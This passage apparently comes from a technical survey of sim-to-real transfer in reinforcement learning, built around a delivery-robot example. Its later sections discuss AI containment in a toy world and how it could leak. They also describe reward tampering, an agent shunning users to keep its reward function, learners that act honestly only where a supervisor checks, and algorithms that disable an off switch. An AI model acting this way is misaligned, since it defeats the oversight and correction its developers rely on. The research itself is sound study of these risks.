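Such a shift could make the robot's records misleading. Suppose human drivers took the short route only when they could see that nobody was working there. Their short trips would have an average full utility of 8.5, while a robot that took the route in all conditions would average 1. More records from the same drivers wouldn't correct this. If the company instead sent the robot along the short route on randomly chosen trips, the choice of route would no longer depend on whether the worker was there, and the average would move towards 1. About 22 such trips would separate 1 from 8.5 by two standard errors. This test would cause some of the harm it measures, because the robot would pass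 the worker on about three of those trips.

Parikh and colleagues say that no further interaction with the real world can reduce the residual ε^m, which seems too strong. The claim holds for a planner that keeps the same family of models, but a randomised trial measures the actual average reward of each action it covers, whatever caused the simulator's error. Their own adaptive planner updates a separate estimate for each state and action, so it would correct a misspecified reward in states it keeps visiting.

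How much a planner could gain by experimenting depends on where the missed value lies. The local gap is the value available from better actions in states that the simulator's preferred policy already visits, and ordinary use eventually closes it. The reachability gap is the value available only in states that this policy doesn't visit. In a chain of states where the simulator underrates only the final reward, by a factor η, the reachability gap is at least (1 − η) · R_max however long the planner waits. In the HIV case study, only deliberate exploration reached a region with little previous testing.

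This division depends on where the robot goes, but it concerns missed opportunities more than unexpected harm. A robot that learned from full utilities would soon discover the problem with the short route, because its policy takes it there, and would switch to the long route. If the worker later left for good, the short route would be worth 8.5, but the robot would never find out because it would no longer go that way. In a later version of the paper, Parikh and colleagues prove that a planner can detect such a hidden change only by departing from its preferred policy, which lowers its return if nothing has changed. While the worker is still there, each test trip loses the robot 7 points on average, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the change must lose at least 7 × 0.75 = 5.25 points on average.

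Unlike the combined formula, the error bound has no term for policy shift, because it uses the largest errors over all states and actions. It also doesn't isolate omitted effects. Wrong rewards appear in both ε^h and ε^m. As with ASTRA, an omitted effect shows up in the data only if the recorded reward includes it.

### Extrinsic and intrinsic gaps

*Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Qian, Storkey and He, 2026) divides the gap between training and deployment differently. It defines the rational value loss of an action as the difference in value between that action and the best one available in the same state, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards. The sum of these losses over a run is the rational value risk. The rational risk gap is the difference between this risk in deployment and its average during training.

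By this measure, the trained robot has a risk of 0 in the simulator, where the short route is best, and 8 − 1 = 7 in reality if the evaluator uses the full utility. Its rational risk gap is therefore 7, while the gap in scores is 9. If the evaluator keeps the simulated utility, the rational risk gap is 0, since the short route is still best on real streets under that utility. A policy that makes equally bad mistakes in both environments also has a gap of 0, so a small gap isn't evidence of good behaviour.

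Qian and colleagues call the part due to a changed environment the extrinsic gap. For a run of H steps it is at most

L_s H · W₁(initial states) + H² L_s (L_p + 1) · W₁(transitions)

W₁ is the Wasserstein distance between the training and real versions. L_s limits how quickly values change between neighbouring states, and L_p limits how quickly a difference in transitions spreads to the visited states. The rest is the intrinsic gap, which comes from learning with limited data while the policy keeps changing. Its bound includes a term for policy drift, L_Π H √(2 ln|A|), where |A| is the number of actions and L_Π limits how much average values can change when the policy changes.

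This drift term is of little use for measuring the actual policy shift. The proof adds up the largest permitted sizes of many small policy updates. But Qian and colleagues use a distance between policies that cannot exceed 1, so their assumption about L_Π already limits the drift to L_Π per step. With two actions, the square root in the term is √(2 ln 2), or about 1.18, and it is larger with more actions, so the term is always looser than that limit. The term also compares the final policy with earlier policies from the same training run, not with the one under which designers checked the utility function.

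They treat a change in reward separately. If the training reward differs from the real one by at most φ at every step (φ is a number here, not the state map), the bound grows by H(H + 1)φ. With ten steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the rational value risk can't exceed 55, and φ = 0.5 alone adds 55 to the bound. The added term is the same whether the policy encounters the wrong reward at every step or never, so it doesn't reflect how policy shift affects omitted harm.

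The experiments tested changed dynamics but not omitted effects. In two small grid games, the training environment replaced between 0% and 70% of the agent's actions with random ones, and the test environment replaced none. The rational risk gap grew with the share of random actions. This agrees with the theory, but random actions also make learning harder, which could have contributed to the larger gap. Regularisation, which discourages overly complex solutions, reduced the gap from 35.3 to 15.1 in one game and from 206.7 to 150.1 in the other at its best setting. Each figure comes from five runs, and the 35.3 had a standard deviation of 22.9. At another setting, regularisation made no difference in the second game.

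### Data for each part of the gap

A company can measure D and O under the reference policy by pairing real trips with simulated ones and scoring each real trip by both the simulated utility and the full utility. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) describes paired trials in which a robot moves the same red box from the same starting position in simulation and in reality. According to the paper, SureSim, a method based on such pairs, works best if the difference between the simulated and real results is nearly constant across trials.

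The delivery robot's differences vary widely between trips. On a short trip, the simulated score exceeds the full utility by 6 points if the street is blocked and by 50 if the worker is there; otherwise the two are equal. The average difference is 9 points and the standard deviation is about 17, so the standard error after 100 short trips is 1.7 points. The difference on blocked trips measures the dynamics error, and the difference on trips past the worker measures the omitted effect, but only if someone assigns the full utility.

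The designers can estimate the effect of policy shift before deployment if the reference policy sometimes takes the short route. About 100 of 1,000 reference deliveries use it, and the designers can predict the trained policy's gap by counting each of these ten times and leaving out the long trips. If the reference policy never takes the short route, they have no short trips to reweight, and the company has to run trials on that route.

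The policy being evaluated also determines where trials are most useful. Parikh and colleagues propose placing experiments where an error would most affect the value of a chosen target policy. For the trained policy, only errors about the short route matter. The reference policy takes the long route with probability 0.9 and the short route with probability 0.1, so if their rewards are equally uncertain, the long route contributes 81 times as much to the variance of the estimated value (0.9² versus 0.1²). An experiment designed to evaluate the reference policy would therefore mostly ignore the short route, where the trained policy does its harm.

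Reweighting can't show that the robot's own use of the street will bring more workers. To find that out, the company has to change the policy and check whether the error per short trip changes. Suppose it raises the share of short trips from 10% to 20%, and the workers' presence rises in proportion, part of the way from 0.2 to 0.4. The robot would then pass a worker on 16.7% of short trips instead of 15%. Detecting this difference at two standard errors would take nearly 4,000 short trips at each level, and about 1,200 trips in total would pass a worker. A roadside camera could record how often workers are present without the robot having to pass them, but the designers would have to suspect beforehand that they should count workers.

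## What guarantees of transfer assume

Several theorems limit the gap with few real trials or none, but they need assumptions about how the simulator relates to reality.

### Training on a class of simulators

Domain randomisation trains one policy in many versions of a simulator. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, applied it to vision by training an object detector only on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. The detector located real objects to within 1.5 cm, accurately enough for a robot to grasp them in clutter. The idea was that with enough variety in the simulator, the real world might look like one more variation.

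Chen and colleagues make this idea an explicit assumption. Their simulator is a class 𝒰 of decision processes that share states, actions and rewards but have different transition probabilities, and one member, M*, is the real environment. Each training run uses a randomly drawn member, and the learner doesn't know which. They suppose that training finds the policy with the highest average value:

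π_DR = argmax_π (1/|𝒰|) Σ_M V_M(π)

This policy can use the history of the run to work out which environment it is in. Suppose a run consists of H deliveries and the class contains two environments, one where the short route stays open and one where it stays blocked. A robot without memory maximizes the simulated utility by always taking the long route, which earns 8 points a trip against an average of 7 for the short route. It therefore loses 2 points a trip whenever the short route is open. A robot with memory tries the short route once and switches if it is blocked, in which case it loses 4 points in total, however long the run.

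The proof for a finite class uses the same idea. Since π_DR has the highest average value, it also has the lowest average best-policy gap. No gap is negative, so for any learning algorithm L,

Gap_{M*}(π_DR) ≤ Σ_M Gap_M(π_DR) ≤ Σ_M Gap_M(L)

L counts as a policy here because a learning algorithm is also a rule for choosing actions from the history. It is therefore enough to find one algorithm that learns quickly in every member of the class. The resulting bounds are

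Gap(π_DR) = O(log³ H) if any two members differ clearly in at least one state and action

Gap(π_DR) = Õ(√H) without that condition

O means "at most a constant times" when H is large, and the tilde means that logarithmic factors are omitted. The second bound also covers infinite classes that meet a smoothness condition. Since the worst possible gap is H, both bounds imply that the average loss per step approaches zero in long runs. The first bound is better only in extremely long runs, because log³ H falls below √H only when H exceeds about 24 million, ignoring the constants and omitted factors.

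The theorem also requires that from any state, some policy can reach any other state within a limited expected number of steps. Without this, Chen and colleagues show that the gap can grow in proportion to H. A policy has to try different actions to identify its environment, and this works only if it can recover from its mistakes. A robot can't undo an injury, so the theorem doesn't cover the accidents that matter most for safety.

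Even when the class contains the right dynamics, the utility can be wrong. Suppose the designers randomise the probability of a blocked street between 0 and 0.5, a range that includes the true value of 0.25. On a single trip, the short route is worth 8.5 on average in these simulators, so π_DR takes it. The policy's real gap is 0 under the simulated utility, as the theorem would suggest, but 8 − 1 = 7 under the full utility. Han and Feng (2026) also warn in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* that domain randomisation and robust training can leave safety risks when a system has dynamics that nobody modelled.

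### Linear systems with hidden states

For infinite classes of simulators, Chen and colleagues' result holds only if random sampling often produces a simulator very close to reality. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) object in *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* that this rarely happens with continuous parameters. If ten independent parameters each had to fall in the right tenth of their range, only one draw in ten billion would succeed.

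Hu and colleagues therefore analyse robust adversarial training, which prepares for the worst member of the class instead of the average one. Their simulators and their real environment are linear systems:

x_{h+1} = A x_h + B u_h + w_h and y_h = C x_h + z_h

Here x is the hidden state, u the action and y the observation, while w and z are normally distributed noise. The learner pays a cost that is quadratic in y and u, so V is now an expected cost and lower is better. For a class ℰ of systems Θ = (A, B, C), training finds

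π_RT = argmin_π max_{Θ∈ℰ} [V_Θ(π) − V_Θ(π_best)]

If the real system belongs to ℰ, its gap can't exceed this maximum, however unlikely a random draw would be to land near it. The theorem is

Gap(π_RT) ≤ Õ(√(δ_ℰ H))

where δ_ℰ measures the complexity of the class. Designers face a trade-off, because a wider class is more likely to contain reality but tends to have a larger δ_ℰ. A nearly matching lower bound shows that no method could do much better than √H.

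The proof assumes that the real system settles down without control, that actions can steer every part of its state, and that the state can eventually be inferred from observations. The last assumption fails if the state includes a worker who affects no sensor reading. The cost function also depends only on observations and actions, so it can't include a harm that the sensors miss.

### Learning to explore in an inaccurate simulator

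In *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024) assume a simulator that has the real states, actions and rewards, and whose transition probabilities are within a total variation distance ε_sim of the real ones for every state, action and step. By the simulation lemma, the simulator's best policy then falls short of the best real-world policy by at most an amount of order ε_sim. They show that direct transfer can't efficiently do better. When a task needs a precise sequence of movements, a small error can make the transferred policy fail every time, and its failures may reveal little about how to succeed.

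They instead use the simulator to train a set of exploratory policies, which together reach as much of the environment as possible. The real robot runs these policies with some random actions mixed in. An ordinary least-squares regression then estimates the values of actions from the data. For a chosen ε and δ, this produces a policy π̂ that satisfies

V_R(π̂) ≥ V_R(π_best) − ε with probability at least 1 − δ

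even when ε is much smaller than ε_sim. The number of real runs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, whereas direct transfer, or simple random exploration without a simulator, can need exponentially many.

A short calculation shows why exploration tolerates more error. Suppose an exploratory policy reaches a state with probability p in the simulator. In a real run of H steps, it reaches that state with probability at least p − Hε_sim, by the same pairing of runs that gives the tight simulation bound. If p is 0.3, H is 10 and ε_sim is 0.01, this lower bound is 0.2, so about 200 or more of 1,000 real runs would reach the state. The simulator's error therefore has to be small relative to the policies' probability of reaching each part of the environment, but it doesn't have to shrink when designers want a more accurate final policy.

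The theorem also requires the transition probabilities to have the form P(s′ | s, a) = f(s, a) · g(s′), where f(s, a) and g(s′) are lists of d numbers and the dot means multiplying them pairwise and adding the results. Policies in the simulator must be able to reach every direction in the space of the features f. The delivery simulator fails this condition if each state has its own feature, because no simulated policy reaches the detour. Finally, the regression must be able to represent the result of planning one step ahead.

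In a real-world test with a robot arm that had to push a puck, exploration transfer succeeded in all six trials and direct transfer in none. But the theorem is only about how many real runs are needed and doesn't account for the harm done in them.

### When the simulator's best policy is best in reality

An inaccurate simulator can still produce the best real policy if it ranks the right action first, as with the blocked street. Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality*, give the exact condition. If the simulator and the real environment share their states and each has a single optimal policy, the two policies are the same if and only if

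argmax_a Q_S(s, a) = argmax_a Q_R(s, a) for every state s

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. This is almost a restatement of what an optimal policy is. *Reticulating Splines*, a lecture post on control theory, mentions a study of autonomous driving in which a simple, inaccurate model of the car worked as well as a more accurate one. The post argues that nobody knows in general how accurate a simulator needs to be.

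Finding a simulator that meets the condition is harder. Anand and colleagues propose adjusting its parameters θ, which can include rewards as well as dynamics, to maximise the real return of the policy trained in it:

θ* ∈ argmax_θ V_R(π_θ), where π_θ is the optimal policy in simulator θ

An inner loop trains the policy, and an outer loop runs it in reality and updates θ. The outer loop has to know how a small change in the simulator would alter the trained policy. Let w be the policy's parameters and g(w, θ) the gradient that training follows, which is zero once training has converged. Differentiating g(w, θ) = 0 gives

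∂w/∂θ = −(∂g/∂w)⁻¹ · ∂g/∂θ

This requires the policy to change smoothly with the simulator, but the delivery robot's best route changes abruptly. It is the short route whenever the simulated probability of a blockage is below one third, and it switches at that point. Most small changes to the simulator therefore leave the route unchanged and give the outer loop nothing to learn from. Anand and colleagues illustrate their method only on simple simulated problems.

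If the company scored real trips by the full utility, any simulator that sent the robot down the long route would be optimal. The designers could get this result by lowering the utility of "short" to 0, its true average over open trips, or by leaving it at 10 and setting the probability of a blocked street to 0.5, which would make the short route worth 7. The false probability would mislead anyone who later used the simulator to decide whether the robot should wait for the worker. Anand and colleagues suggest choosing, among the simulators with the best real performance, the one that predicts reality most accurately, which would rule out the false probability. Each round of the outer loop still deploys a policy before anyone knows whether it is safe.

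### Constraints checked in a model

To limit harm separately from performance, safety researchers often add a constraint:

maximise V_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ ℓ

J_C is the expected total of a separate cost, and ℓ is its limit. If each trip past the worker adds 1 to this cost, the reference policy has an expected cost of 0.015 per delivery and the trained policy has one of 0.15. A limit of 0.05 would then allow the reference policy but not the trained policy, however fast the deliveries were.

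*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) aims to satisfy such a constraint in reality using only simulated data. It assumes that every randomised simulator is within a limited Wasserstein distance of the true dynamics. The method adds a penalty to the cost wherever the simulators' predictions of the next state differ, so the policy keeps a larger safety margin there. In an example on the project page, these differences rose sharply when a robot stumbled or flipped over. But the simulators differ only in what their designers varied. If none of them contains the worker, they all predict that the short route is harmless. Some earlier work made the stronger assumption that safety-related dynamics stay the same after transfer. *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* aims to remove that assumption.

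A constraint can fail after transfer even if performance hardly changes. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) gives the example of a robot arm that still places objects accurately but exceeds its force limits. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) measured this effect by moving a drone's policy to a second, more detailed simulator. The penalty for deviating from the desired velocity differed by only 13.2%, but across 100 flights the drone's deepest incursion into obstacles averaged 18.8 mm, up from 0.1 mm, and the worst was 97.1 mm. The paper suggests training with slightly enlarged obstacles. The real drone had no incursions, but it was tested on only a tenth of the cases, and ten flights without an incursion are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%.

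Formal verification replaces test runs with a proof that covers a range of inputs. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) applies it to a separate safety module, or shield, and certifies 77.1% of the module's possible inputs as safe. In 18 runs on a real robot, the shielded policy had no collisions, while 27.8% of runs without the shield ended in one. The success rate was 61.1% with or without the shield. As long as the safety sensors are properly calibrated, errors elsewhere in the robot can make it fail its task but don't invalidate the proof. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) also accepts statistical checks in place of a proof, and reports that a larger verified operating region was essential for successful deployment on hardware.

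### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed extending this approach to AI systems in general in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. If W is the set of possibilities that the world model allows, one form of the guarantee is

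P_w(the specification holds | π) ≥ 1 − ε for every w in W

Critics object that the proof covers only the model. Suppose the delivery robot's specification is "never come within a metre of a person", but its world model contains no people. The verifier could prove that the robot satisfies the specification on every route, and the robot would still drive within a metre of the worker.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the guarantee is relative to the world model, but they argue that the model doesn't have to be exact if it represents its own uncertainty, including uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to. They also rank world models by how well people can check them, from learned black boxes up to models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws. A sound abstraction allows for everything that can really happen, so it serves the same purpose as assuming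 that a class of simulators contains the real environment.

This answer works for unknown quantities. If the designers allow the probability of meeting a worker on the short route to be anything from 0 to 1, the verifier can't certify that route, but it can still certify the long one. The answer works less well when nobody has thought of workers at all. A model that allowed for any unforeseen hazard on any street would cover the worker, but then the verifier couldn't certify the long route either. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) lists rare physical events and human responses among the things ordinary simulation misses, and calls for formal or statistical links between safety claims in simulation and in the real world.

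### Certifying a policy with real data

A statistical link of this kind can make the safety guarantee independent of the simulator's accuracy. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, start with a baseline policy π that already operates safely in reality. A simulator proposes a candidate policy π̃, and a test then uses the baseline's real records to decide whether to deploy it. The test relies on the identity

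J_C(π̃) = E_π[Σ_t γ^t · ρ_t · c_t], with ρ_t = Π_{i≤t} π̃(a_i | s_i)/π(a_i | s_i)

where c_t is the cost at step t. The weight ρ_t corrects for how much more or less often the candidate would have chosen the recorded actions. With the delivery robot's reference policy as the baseline and the always-short policy as the candidate, this is the reweighting of short trips described earlier. The estimated cost is 0.1 × 0.15 × 10 = 0.15, which is correct, and the robot never had to run the candidate.

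An average from limited data could be too low by luck, so the test needs an upper limit on the true cost. It obtains one from an imaginary gambler. After scaling the weighted costs Y_n to lie between 0 and 1, the gambler starts with a capital of K₀ = 1 and bets that their mean is below m:

K_n = K_{n−1} · (1 + λ_n(m − Y_n))

λ_n is the size of the bet, chosen before seeing Y_n. If the mean really is m, the gambler has no advantage, and the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The upper limit is the highest m against which the gambler hasn't yet won that much. It holds at every sample size simultaneously, so the company can check after each batch and stop as soon as the limit, plus an allowance for costs beyond the recorded horizon, falls below ℓ.

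Under the theorem, the probability that the candidate's true expected cost exceeds this total is at most α. For an unlimited series of updates, Tangri and Calliess divide a lifetime error budget among the tests. In the simplest division, successive tests get 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on of the budget, and these fractions add up to 1. If the budget is 5%, the probability that any deployed policy ever violates the limit is at most 5%, provided the initial policy is safe. A poor simulator leads to poor candidates and increases the amount of real data required, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee.

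Certification can require a lot of data. Suppose the limit is 0.05 and the candidate takes the short route on 20% of trips, for a true cost of 0.03. Even a conventional test with a fixed sample would need roughly 400 baseline deliveries to have a 50% chance of certifying the candidate at the 95% level. In longer runs, the weights for individual actions multiply, so if the candidate is 1.2 times as likely as the baseline to take each of 50 actions, the run has a weight of about 9,100.

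The proof therefore assumes a known maximum weight. If real weights exceed that maximum, the test cuts them off and can underestimate the cost. The baseline must also sometimes take every action the candidate might take. If the baseline never took the short route, every recorded trip would have a weight of zero and the always-short candidate would appear to have no cost. The designers must not use the current baseline's real data to train or select the candidate. Someone must also record trips past the worker as a cost.

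Finally, the environment must respond to the candidate policy as it did to the baseline. This assumption fails if heavy use of the short route brings repair crews. The always-short policy's true cost would then be 0.30, above the limit of 0.2, but the test would eventually certify the policy because its estimated cost would be 0.15.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) instead lets the robot learn in the real world and return to a conservative policy when its model predicts too much risk. The paper proves that the robot stays safe throughout learning, but only if the conservative policy is safe in the real world, which a simulator that omits the worker can't establish.

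The table compares the main results by their assumptions. Most treat the real and simulated states as the same, so the state map doesn't merge any states. "Fixed dynamics" means that the transition probabilities for a given state and action don't depend on the robot's policy.

| Result | Real environment in the class? | Shared utility function? | Known state map? | Fixed dynamics? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
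| Domain randomisation (Chen and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Same states | Yes |
| Robust adversarial training (Hu and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, a known cost | Hidden states, same kind of observations | Yes |
| Exploration transfer (Wagenmaker and colleagues) | No, but within ε_sim | Yes | Same states | Yes |
| Sim-to-real optimality (Anand and colleagues) | No | No, but real rewards must be measurable | Same states | Yes |
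| Pessimistic randomisation (As and colleagues) | No, but within a limited distance | Yes, including the safety cost | Same states | Yes |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Yes, the world model must allow for it | The specification must cover the harm | Real situations must correspond to modelled ones | Not if the world model includes the feedback |
| Certification from real data (Tangri and Calliess) | No | Not for the guarantee, but real costs must be recorded | Same states | Yes |

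## When the learner can affect or recognise the simulator

The theorems about transfer treat a simulator as a mathematical object whose states, probabilities and utilities cannot be changed from outside. But a simulator is also a program running on a computer in the real world. The score that guides training is a number in that computer's memory, and it matches the simulated utility only while the hardware and software work as the designers intended.

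If a learner can change that number by other means, the gap between the recorded score and the real value has an extra term:

recorded score − V_R(π) = [recorded score − V_S(π)] + D(π) + O(π)

As before, D is the dynamics error and O contains the omitted effects. The delivery robot can only choose a route in its simulator, so its extra term is zero. A learner that can write files or send messages has more ways to change the number.

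A learner can also make a simulator's results misleading without affecting the simulator. If the learner can tell from its observations whether it is in the simulator or the real world, it can behave well in the simulator and badly in the real world.

### Circuits that used their surroundings

Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes a search that exploited physical effects its designer hadn't considered. Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. A computer connected ten transistors in different arrangements on a real circuit board, measured their output, and bred new arrangements from the best ones. Because transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, Layzell also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was only noise.

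Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They had apparently amplified radio signals from nearby PCs, and these signals stayed steady during each two-millisecond measurement. Tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial. In earlier experiments, some circuits had worked only while Layzell's oscilloscope was connected to them, and some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

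The search had no model of the laboratory. It kept whatever circuits scored well, even those that would probably fail in another room because they depended on equipment Layzell regarded as outside the experiment.

Bird and Layzell argue that evolving a radio like this in simulation is practically impossible, because programmers decide in advance how a circuit can interact with its surroundings and include only what they think is relevant. This limit has a safety benefit, since a simulated circuit can't exploit radio waves that the program doesn't represent. But the same limit is why the delivery robot's simulator has no worker.

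Layzell's circuits were physical from the start, so they aren't evidence that a simulated learner could reach the computer it runs on. To do that, the learner would need a channel, such as a software fault or a network connection. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

### An AI that cares only about a toy world

One proposal is to give the AI a goal that leaves it no reason to affect anything outside the simulation, even if it can. Suppose an AI is trying to achieve some result in a toy world on a computer. If its goal is to put the physical computer into a certain state, taking over other machines could help. But if its goal concerns only the toy world as an abstract calculation, nothing it does to real machines can help, just as tampering with a calculator doesn't change the sum of two numbers.

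Engineers could give the toy world realistic physics and build the AI's designs in reality. When a design failed, they would look for the difference in physics that explained the failure, correct the toy world and try again.

One critic doubted that the AI would be indifferent to real computing power, since more of it would help the AI find better solutions. The proposer replied that the AI is itself part of the abstract calculation, which contains no human operators and no spare computers. A plan to manipulate the operators would waste effort in that calculation, so an accurate simulation of the AI would reject the plan too. The critic had called an earlier version of this reply fatalistic and hard to reconcile with an agent that has preferences. The reply describes an AI that already has the right goal, and the proposal doesn't explain how to train one.

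Another critic expected the toy world to leak, and compared it to quantum cryptography, which is secure in theory. Early devices sometimes sent several particles instead of one, which eavesdroppers could exploit. The proposer replied that information always leaks out, if only because people read the results, and that this is harmless if the AI has no incentive to exploit it. Influences that leak in are more serious because they alter the calculation, but the proposer hoped error-correcting hardware could prevent them.

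An objection about how the AI would search for solutions is harder to answer. A useful toy world would be too complex to optimise directly, so the AI would look for simpler models of it. One model might describe the toy world as a program running inside our physical world. This is false of the toy world as an abstract calculation, but the model would pass if the AI tested it by exploiting a leak, because the program does run on a physical computer. Designers could specify the AI's model in advance, but the critic thought that a powerful AI would have to search for models.

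Critics also doubted that the designs would work in reality, because human engineers apply many unstated constraints that the toy world would lack. The proposer agreed that this would limit the method, but noted that many engineering tasks need no more physics than people already know. Better physics also wouldn't add an effect that the simulation leaves out, such as the harm to the worker on the short route.

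The proposer also saw a danger that the designs themselves might contain an agent that works out which world it is in, does its job in the toy world, and then behaves differently in reality. Engineers could reject designs that contain agents, or allow only agents that also care only about the toy world. When a critic asked for a specific method, the proposer agreed that one was needed but had none to offer.

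### Agents inside their environment

The toy-world proposal depends on a boundary between the AI and everything else. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two imaginary agents to explain what such a boundary provides. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold all of it in his mind, and he doesn't have to think about himself because he isn't in the game. Emmy is part of the world she wants to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't store a complete model of it. She is made of the same kind of parts as her surroundings, so they can change her and she can change herself. She also has no well-defined input or output channels.

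Demski and Garrabrant call an agent "dualistic" if it is separate from its environment and "embedded" if it is part of that environment. If we model the simulator and the real environment as two decision processes, the learner is dualistic in both. The real environment has more states, but the policy is still outside it, and nothing in it can alter the policy. Demski and Garrabrant survey the problems embedded agents raise but don't offer a finished theory to replace the decision process.

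Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, make a smaller change to the usual model. They let the policy itself vary over time:

π_{t+1} = C(π_t, s_t, a_t)

The function C describes how the present state and action can alter the policy, for example by damaging the machine that stores it. An agent that allows for such changes when it predicts the results of a policy has a reason to prevent them, unlike an agent that assumes it will follow the policy forever.

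They also relate the designers' utility to the agent's:

true value ≥ value by the agent's own utility − misalignment

Misalignment is the average absolute difference between the two utility functions over the histories that the agent's actual behaviour produces. For the trained delivery robot on real streets, misalignment equals the omitted effect of 7.5 points, and the bound gives its true value exactly. Unlike worst-case bounds, this one depends on which histories the policy produces.

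Everitt and Hutter recommend a method called "simulation optimisation", which has nothing to do with training in a simulator. An ordinary reinforcement learner maximises the rewards it will receive, Σ_k γ^k r_k, so it can profit from changing the device that issues them. Under simulation optimisation, the agent predicts possible futures and scores them all with its present reward function R_t:

Σ_k γ^k R_t(h_k)

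where h_k is the predicted history of actions and observations up to step k. In one of their hypothetical cases, a program that maintains a computer system finds that it can raise its reward enormously by overwriting one variable in memory. With simulation optimisation, overwriting the variable gains nothing, because the present reward function judges the predicted state of the system and ignores the future variable. The agent could still gain by feeding itself false observations. The method also requires an agent that can separate its predictions from its scoring.

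*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) calls the same idea "current-RF optimization", where RF stands for reward function. The 2018 report's successor, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), notes that, as a side effect, such an agent may protect its current reward function if it foresees changes to it. In one example, the agent avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. A delivery robot built this way might avoid the engineers who came to tell it about the worker.

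Another approach keeps the boundary between agent and environment but specifies what crosses it. A "Cartesian world model" consists of environmental states, observations, the agent's internal states and its actions, and the agent's utility function can apply to any of these. For instance, an agent that values observations could be satisfied with a virtual reality, while one that values environmental states would refuse it.

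In most cases, however, observers can't tell from behaviour which kind of utility function an agent has, because several kinds can produce the same actions. This is a problem for the toy-world proposal, since an AI that cares about the abstract calculation and one that cares about the physical computer could pass all the same tests until the second found a way out of the toy world.

The framework's developers acknowledge that its boundary is a modelling choice and that nobody knows what an agent would do if it discovered this. One critic argues that such boundaries are real, because cell membranes and fences approximately separate an inside from an outside.

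### When the executed action differs from the chosen one

A narrower model covers one common way for the outside world to interfere with a learner, which is to change its actions. A supervisor may override a dangerous choice, or a damaged motor may fail to carry out a command. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, add one function to the usual decision process:

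P_A(a | π, s)

This is the probability that action a occurs in state s when the learner's policy is π. It can depend on the whole policy, so the model can represent a supervisor who checks what the learner would do in other states before letting it act.

Learning algorithms that agree in an ordinary decision process can behave differently here. Q-learning updates the value of the action that actually occurred:

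Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [R + γ max_{a′} Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where α is the size of the update. If a supervisor replaces a risky action with a safe one, the result counts towards the safe action. The maximum over a′ also assumes that the learner will get its choice at the next step. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning therefore converges to the policy that would be best without any overrides, provided every action continues to occur in every state.

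Evolution strategies instead try out whole policies and keep those with the highest total reward, so they take overrides into account and can learn to avoid them. Sarsa, which estimates an action's value from the reward and the value of the next action, can ignore overrides or account for them, depending on how a programmer adapts it. "Virtual Sarsa" uses the next action the policy chose, so it ignores overrides. "Empirical Sarsa" uses the next action that occurred, so it allows for future overrides but not for one in the present step.

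Langlois and Everitt tested these algorithms in an environment where a learner chooses between a simulated task and a real one. It can complete either task honestly or exploit a flaw in the scoring. In the simulated task, honest completion earns a reward of 0 and exploiting the flaw earns 1. In the real task, the rewards are 2 and 3. Before the real task, a supervisor tests the learner's policy on the simulated one. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor ends the real task with a reward of −3. The learner gets the task it didn't choose 10% of the time.

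| Algorithm | Task chosen | Simulated task | Real task | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but supervisor intervenes | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but supervisor intervenes | 0.6 |
| Honest policy, for comparison | Real | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

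Each algorithm's policy was the same in all 100 training runs. The averages are calculated from the rewards above. Evolution strategies found the highest-reward policy, which behaves honestly only where the supervisor checks. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low rewards, because their failures make the flaw in the scoring obvious.

Ignoring modifications to the learner's actions isn't always safe. In another test, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left an off switch alone, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled it. But when drinking whisky made the learner's later actions partly random, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank it and the other two avoided it. Designers can get good behaviour in both cases by recording the action the learner intended while drunk, which treats drunkenness as part of the environment's transitions,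 but they have to decide in advance which interference the learner should notice.

*Discovering Agents* (2022) redraws the model as a causal graph in which the learner's decision can't depend on the outcome of the override. It also notes that a learner that ignores what is known about overrides will generally get less reward. If a developer switches to a more effective optimiser, the learner may therefore lose the indifference that made Q-learning safe around the off switch.

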